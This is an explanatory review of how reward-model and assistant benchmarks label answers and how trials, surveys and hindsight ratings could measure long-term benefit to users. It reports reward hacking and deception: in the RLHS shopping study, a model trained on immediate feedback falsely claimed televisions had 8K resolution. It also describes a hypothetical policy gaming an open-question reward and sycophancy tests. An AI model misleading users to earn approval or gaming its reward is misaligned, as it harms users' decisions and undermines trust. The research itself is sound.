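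A developer could convert a benchmark of graded answers into a reward-model benchmark by pairing a high-graded and a low-graded answer to the same request and having people check the pair. The labels would still be based on rules for how the assistant should behave. For example, a rule might favour helping users to make an important decision themselves. An answer that followed this rule would get the same grade even if users who received that help made worse decisions and wished the assistant had simply answered.

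HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, which Rumage (2025) describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the benchmark tested 15 models with 800 prompts on subjects such as body image, unhealthy attachment and relationship stress. Many models did better when told to prioritise humane principles, but most became harmful when told to disregard them, and only four kept their safeguards under pressure.

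These instructions would make it easy to create pairs of answers to each prompt. A model's answer under humane instructions would be labelled better than its answer under the opposite instructions. Using the same model for both would limit differences in style. Somebody would have to check the pairs, though, because a model that ignored the harmful instructions would produce two good answers. The labels would represent the organisation's principles of good conduct, judged on one reply at a time. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, a post by one of the benchmark's developers, acknowledges that other methods are needed for questions such as whether an assistant fosters dependence over a long relationship.

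*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which covers seven areas: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. Specialised LLM judges evaluate answers to 1,229 objective and subjective questions.

The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises a weakness in any one area. An assistant that scores 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would get about 66, compared with an ordinary average of about 79. A developer could turn the objective questions into pairs of right and wrong answers, as in JudgeBench. For the subjective questions, the developer could pair answers with clearly different grades, but these grades are a language model's forecasts of what helps people flourish. If people who followed the higher-rated financial advice ended up poorer,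 the forecast would be wrong, and the benchmark could not detect this. People also disagree about what makes a good answer on faith.

ImpactBench also tests assistants against experts' criteria for well-being. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* explains that every score links to its conversations and that experts and communities can revise or retire criteria when new evidence appears. This is useful because a study of users could eventually overturn a bad criterion. However, individual scores would still come from experts' views, not from the users in the conversations. Developers could extract pairs of replies to similar messages from the open conversations, but differences in the earlier conversation would make the pairs less closely matched than HumaneBench's.

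### Where each benchmark's labels come from

The table groups the benchmarks by their main kind of label, though some use more than one kind and the divisions are matters of judgement. The last column shows that a label can be wrong in many ways even if it doesn't depend on what later happens to the user.

| Benchmark | Tests | Main kind of label | What would make a label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
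| RewardBench: Chat; RMB | Reward models | Immediate preference | Readers prefer the other answer |
| PPE: human votes | Reward models | Immediate preference | The voter misread or misclicked |
| Personalized RewardBench | Reward models | Immediate preference | The user wanted something else |
| MRMBench, except harmlessness | Reward models | Immediate preference | Other raters judge the answer differently |
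| RoleRMBench | Reward models | Immediate preference | Readers find the other reply better |
| HEART | People and assistants | Immediate preference | Readers find the other reply more supportive |
| EQ-Bench | Assistants | Immediate preference, by a model | Readers disagree with the judge |
| PRMB | Reward models | Forecast of benefit | Practitioners choose the other reply |
| EMPA | Assistants | Forecast of benefit, by a model | Real people react differently |
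| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Assistants | Forecast of benefit, by models | Experts disagree with the judges |
| RewardBench: other categories; RM-Bench; JudgeBench; PPE: correctness; RewardBench 2 | Reward models or judges | Conduct rule | The answer breaks the rule after all |
| MRMBench: harmlessness | Reward models | Conduct rule | The answer is more or less harmful than rated |
| Shapira and colleagues' test | Reward models | Conduct rule | The user's belief is true |
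| Beacon; Syco-Bench; other sycophancy pairs | Assistants | Conduct rule | Agreement is appropriate |
| ELEPHANT | Assistants | Conduct rule | The user deserves support |
| EmoBench | Assistants | Conduct rule | The answer key is wrong |
| HumanAgencyBench; HumaneBench; ImpactBench | Assistants | Conduct rule | The grader misapplies the criteria |

None of these benchmarks bases its labels on outcomes observed later. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues come closer, but they recorded only what participants intended to do, and they compare groups of participants without labelling individual pairs of replies.

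This negative finding comes from a narrow search of three queries on a preprint server, for reward-model benchmarks on empathy, sycophancy and mental health in papers from September 2025 onwards. No query targeted autonomy, using observed outcomes as labels, or converting assistant tests into pairs for reward models. The search found no such conversion of ELEPHANT, HumanAgencyBench, HumaneBench or the Flourishing AI Benchmark, but one could easily exist, and so could a benchmark with outcome labels.

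## How could a benchmark measure long-term benefit to users?

The most practical way to measure long-term benefit is to use labels that are cheap to collect and run a few randomised trials to check that those labels predict how users fare. Researchers can't label every item with observed outcomes, because comparing a single pair of answers could require more than 3,000 participants. Evidence about later benefit can come from ratings given in hindsight, follow-up surveys, trials and expert forecasts.

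### Ratings given in hindsight

People who compare two answers have to guess what each would lead to, and a persuasive answer can distort the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this guesswork with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the simulation.

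The researchers built three settings in which a chatbot advises on purchases, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping setting, the user has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the user has to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the user, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting and trained smaller Llama models on them.

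They also calculated a true utility for each exchange. It is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 gives a utility of 0.67.

After PPO training on immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. In one example, a model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with hindsight gave a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18.

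Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO, with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
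| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A benchmark that used the first ratings as labels would treat these two chatbots as equally good. The second ratings clearly separate the chatbots and took only a few more minutes to collect.

But shopping is an easy case, because the simulator only has to look up whether the television has 8K resolution. For advice about leaving a partner, there is no record of the outcome to look up. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for misleading people. In support of this, training still produced a positive utility (0.12) when the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes. However, a simulator with a consistent bias would still train the chatbot to give bad advice.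 If every simulated resignation led to a better job, hindsight ratings would favour answers that urge people to resign.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose that benefits in each period lie between r_min and r_max, and that each period counts γ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N periods changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

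γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With weekly periods and ten weeks of hindsight, this is 31% of the largest possible difference if γ is 0.9, but 90% if γ is 0.99. Ten weeks is long enough to judge a television, but it could miss most of the effects of a career change.

A benchmark could apply the method to the first section's example, in which a user asks for help with a presentation. Labellers would read the script and the rehearsal plan, each with an account of how the talk went, and then choose between them. If a language model wrote those accounts, the label would still be a forecast of benefit, though a more explicit one than a reader's first impression.

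### Follow-up surveys

Observing real outcomes requires contacting users again. Anderson and colleagues suggest opt-in surveys days or weeks after a conversation. The surveys could use established scales, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Because these scales are broad, Anderson and colleagues would add questions about the particular decision or behaviour.

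A survey alone can't show whether the assistant caused a change. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users of companion chatbots and reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The chatbots may have caused this, but it's also possible that people turn to chatbots when their friendships are fading, and that people whose lives improve stop using them. Of the 439 users, 108 had stopped using them by the follow-up.

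### Randomised trials of AI advice

Random assignment solves this problem, because the groups differ at the start only by chance. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as depression, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single well-being score.

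At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups' well-being was 0.09 lower than the control group's, relative to each group's starting level. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). In every condition, about 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short tests for depression and anxiety.

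Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied longer contact in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had human experiences. One group of participants talked to a version every weekday for four weeks, and another group had only one conversation.

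*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised relationship advice over five days. One assistant had a memory of earlier conversations, one used a survey the participant had filled in, and one had no personal information. A fourth trial, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), compared a single session with a purpose-built chatbot to a survey-only session.

| Trial | Participants | Contact with the AI | Comparison | Last measurement | Result |
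|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One conversation | Conversation about hobbies | 2–3 weeks later | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 | Every weekday for four weeks | One conversation | About a month after the start | No discernible benefit to psychosocial health |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five daily conversations | Assistant without personal information | Fifth session | No difference in regret |
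| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | 203 in the first survey | One session | Surveys only | 7 days later | Sustained reduction in distress |

The breakup trial's positive result shows that a short exchange can have effects that last at least a week. This is consistent with Luettgau and colleagues' result, because their control group also talked to GPT-4o. Their trial shows that personal advice did no more for well-being than a conversation about hobbies, but both may have had an effect.

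Luettgau and colleagues could also have missed small effects. They did no formal power analysis, and only about one participant in nine was in the control group. With groups of those sizes, a simple comparison of follow-up scores would reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more. But they compared each person's follow-up score with their earlier one, which makes the test more sensitive.

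By the end of Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose assistant used the survey. The choice of outcome matters because a well-being scale would probably miss this change, although it bears directly on users' independence. Every group talked to an AI, however, so the trial can't show whether the AI caused the drop or whether five days of questions about relationships would have caused it anyway.

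### Expert forecasts checked against outcomes

Experts can judge answers much faster than researchers can run a trial, and their judgements are useful labels if they predict what happens to users. In Kumar, Chahal and colleagues' *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), experts compared language models' advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and on effectiveness, and preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure. But they judged effectiveness by reading the advice. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o's advice had no lasting advantage for well-being over a conversation about hobbies. These results can both be true, since advice can be better than Reddit's without having a lasting advantage over such a conversation.

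To check forecasts, researchers could ask experts for probabilities before a trial starts. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that the users of assistant A will be better off than the users of assistant B, and makes the same forecast for ten different trials. If A wins only six, the expert is overconfident. The expert's Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), would be 0.28. Lower scores are better, so the expert would do worse than somebody who always answered 50%, which would score 0.25.

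One expert's opinion may not be enough even for the simpler question of how harmful a piece of advice is. Luettgau and colleagues asked licensed clinicians, counsellors and occupational coaches to rate this on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers left out the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples. This makes the labels more consistent, but it probably removes some of the hardest cases, where a good forecast would be most useful.

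### Why outcomes can't label every item

The size of a trial depends mainly on the size of the effect it has to detect. Let d be the difference between two groups' average outcomes, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

If d is 0.1, comparing two answers takes about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total. Comparing two answers to each of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts would take about 5.9 million people, and most of the prompts have four answers. If there were no real differences, about 93 prompts would still show a statistically significant one by chance.

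An effect of d = 0.1 may still matter, because one answer is a small part of anyone's life. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, reported standardised coefficients for the app's effect over time of −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. These aren't on the same scale as d, but they suggest that small effects are realistic even for a whole app.

Giving each answer to one user and labelling the happier user's answer as better wouldn't work either. With an effect size of d = 0.1, a random user who got the better answer has only a 53% chance of being happier than a random user who got the other one, so almost half the labels would be wrong.

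Researchers can use a smaller sample if they also measure well-being before the trial. If the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the required sample by about half, to 800 per group. Dropout and multiple outcomes increase the required sample. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 with 90% power, including a correction for testing many outcomes. The simple formula for a single test gives about 234.

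Participants are also hard to find. To compare two replies to someone who has just quarrelled with a sister about their mother's care, researchers need a trial with thousands of people in much the same position. They could ask people to imagine the quarrel, but then they would have no real relationship to follow up.

### Checking a cheap label with a few trials

The alternative is to test whole assistants instead of individual answers. A developer would start with an easily collected label, such as an expert forecast or a rubric that rewards helping users to reach their own decisions. The developer would then build assistants that score differently on this label, for example by using reward models that give it different weights. Researchers would randomly assign people to the assistants for several weeks and measure how those people fare. If assistants that score higher on the label consistently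 produce better outcomes, the label can serve as a surrogate, a quick measurement used in place of a slow one.

Ten trials with 3,140 people each would be expensive, but the total of 31,400 people is about half a percent of the 5.9 million needed to label RewardBench 2. The trials would need to cover different subjects, since a label that predicts outcomes for career advice may not predict them for grief.

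Ten trials still give only ten data points, so a correlation between label and outcome would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Random error in each trial makes that threshold harder to reach. If the true effects varied by about 0.05 standard deviations between trials, even a perfect label would have an expected correlation of only about 0.81 with the measured effects. Ten trials could therefore confirm a very good label but would often miss a moderately useful one.

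A correlation among individual users is much easier to find, but it isn't enough to show that advice is good if people follow it. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who followed the advice gained 0.11 more on the combined well-being score than those who didn't. But those who followed advice about hobbies gained at least as much, by 0.17, so people who follow advice may have been more ready to make changes.

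The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from following advice, though. Talking about a personal problem raised the share of people who followed the advice by about 16 percentage points. If following it really added 0.11, the group's average gain would be only about 0.02, well within the trial's margin of error. To test this label properly, researchers would need assistants that differ much more in how often people follow their advice.

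Time spent with an assistant is easy to record, but it seems to be a weak surrogate for long-term benefit. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, studied users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. After adjusting for users' starting levels, active days, sessions and minutes each explained between 0.58% and 2.15% of the variation in psychological functioning or in users' working relationship with the chatbot at week four. The number of messages predicted neither. The study had no random assignment, so even these small associations may not be effects of using Ash. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

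Kirk and colleagues' trial allows a direct comparison of two labels that are easy to collect, ratings of engagement and ratings of helpfulness. In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Relationship-seeking versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Participants did not rate these versions as more helpful, and this did not change over the month. Helpfulness would therefore have been a less misleading label than engagement here, but one trial with a null result is far from enough to validate it.

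### How optimisation can break a valid label

A label that predicts outcomes today may stop predicting them once developers train on it. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose trials show that users do better with assistants that ask open questions, perhaps because those assistants also consider the user's circumstances. If a developer then rewards open questions, the policy can get the reward without considering those circumstances any more than before. It can end every reply with "How does that make you feel?", and might do so even when someone needs to know whether chest pain is an emergency. The label for open questions would still be accurate, but an open question would no longer indicate what made the earlier assistants useful.

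Training can also push a policy outside the range that the trials covered. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and that stronger versions put people off. If a trial compared only cold and moderate versions, its results would suggest that more warmth is always better, and a policy trained on them could overshoot the best level.

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment is the clearest example of such a failure. As training on immediate feedback progressed, the satisfaction rating rose steadily while true utility fell. The gap was larger with PPO than with DPO. Developers therefore need to test a label against outcomes both before and after training, with the algorithm and amount of training they intend to use.

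The later test may be harder. If a label predicts a gain of 0.1 standard deviations from training, but half the improvement on the label comes from tricks that don't help users, the real gain is 0.05. Detecting that takes about 6,280 people per group, four times as many as detecting a gain of 0.1. A developer could also keep one label out of training and use it as a check, though that label would need its own validation.

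### A mode trained for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues would use long-term outcomes to train their proposed opt-in mode as well as to evaluate it. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

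They describe several obstacles, each with a counterpart in benchmark design. One is the time horizon, because preference labels cover only the next reply, while regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear. A benchmark also has to fix a horizon, and the choice can reverse the label. For example, an honest comment about a weak job application may make someone feel worse tonight but better next month.

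The second obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which of many actions caused a result. If someone exchanges 40 messages with an assistant over a month and then says the assistant made a decision harder, no single reply is obviously the cause. Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores single replies, for example on whether they encourage the user to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a value model to predict a conversation's outcome from its first part. The third compares whole conversations by how they turned out.

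A value model can turn one late result into feedback on every reply. If Φ is its prediction, each reply can earn a bonus of

γ Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply).

With γ at 1, a reply that raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60% gets a bonus of 0.1. Over a whole conversation, the intermediate predictions cancel out, so in theory these bonuses don't change which policy is best. They make learning easier, but Anderson and colleagues point out that somebody still has to specify what a good outcome is.

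The remaining obstacle is harm that builds up over a whole conversation or many conversations, which Anderson and colleagues call trajectory-level harm. Suppose each of 40 replies lowers a user's well-being by 0.005 standard deviations, and the effects add up. A trial of a single reply would need about 628,000 people per group to detect the harm. A trial of all 40 would need fewer than 400 per group, because the combined effect would be 0.2 standard deviations. For this kind of harm, testing whole conversations is more realistic and much cheaper. Standard reward-model benchmarks score one reply at a time, so they would need a different kind of item to measure it.

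Anderson and colleagues set out a position and did not build the mode, so it isn't known whether such training would work. They also consider whether product features, such as warnings or a choice of roles, would be enough without new training, and argue that a model trained for short-term approval would keep working against them. That is plausible but also untested.

### Paternalism and the user's own values

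Many people would object to an assistant that decides what is good for them. Coaching can become coercive, and a benchmark that rewards particular outcomes would encourage developers to steer everyone towards them. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and be able to switch it off. They concede that opt-in design doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface wording also steer people. They want these audited as well.

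Sharma and colleagues make a deeper version of the objection in their disempowerment study. They regard values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", not a set of good values that developers should train into an assistant. On this view, an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions. An assistant that persuaded people to put family before career could disempower them even if their life satisfaction rose.

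This is a strong argument against scoring assistants on how far users move towards an approved way of life, but a weaker one against measuring outcomes at all, since researchers can ask whether users' beliefs are accurate and whether their actions fit their values. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment relies on both. They also accept that deference can be harmless and that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people, as with those who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. A benchmark should therefore not count every delegated task as harm.

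### Disagreement about what well-being is

Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied desires, the development of human capacities or something else, and a benchmark's labels depend on which view its designers choose. For example, someone who gives up a comfortable job to care for a parent may have fewer pleasant days but a stronger sense of meaning. An answer that encouraged this choice could score higher if the labels measured meaning than if they measured pleasure.

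Anderson and colleagues say their proposal doesn't depend on any single theory, because all the theories give reasons to doubt that immediate satisfaction is enough. That supports measuring more than satisfaction, but it doesn't settle which answer to label as better when the scales conflict. A benchmark could report the scales separately and leave out items on which they disagree. It would then cover the less controversial part of well-being, such as avoiding regretted purchases, but measure little about the hardest personal decisions.

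A trial could also let participants name the outcome they care about before it starts. This accounts for differences between people and would reduce the worry about paternalism. But as with thumbs-up ratings, users with false beliefs may report good results, so this measure would need a separate check on accuracy.

### Privacy in follow-up

Following users for weeks could require sensitive information about their health, relationships and money. Companies could also use "well-being" as an excuse for surveillance. Survey answers may be unrepresentative because people who are doing badly might not respond. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect users' lives without anyone checking those effects.

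That comparison doesn't justify collecting more data, but there is a stronger case for a few separate trials. Paid volunteers can consent to a particular study, and nobody has to monitor ordinary users. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, told participants afterwards which assistant they had used and let them ask to have their data permanently removed. Validating a label this way needs thousands of volunteers, while using real outcomes as a continuous training signal could mean following up with a product's users indefinitely.

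### Tasks for which immediate preference is enough

The last objection is that this effort is unnecessary for most requests. Anderson and colleagues largely agree. They consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, retrieval, summaries and many other productivity tasks, and would leave the default assistant as it is. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works, so a month-long trial would add little.

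The subject of a request is an imperfect guide to which tasks are safe, though. Buying a television is an ordinary task, yet participants in Liang and colleagues' study rated a misleading chatbot as highly as an honest one until they learned what they had bought. They couldn't check the chatbot's claims when they first rated it. A developer deciding where to spend money on follow-up could start with requests whose answers users can't check right away, including legal, medical and financial questions, and with conversations about relationships.
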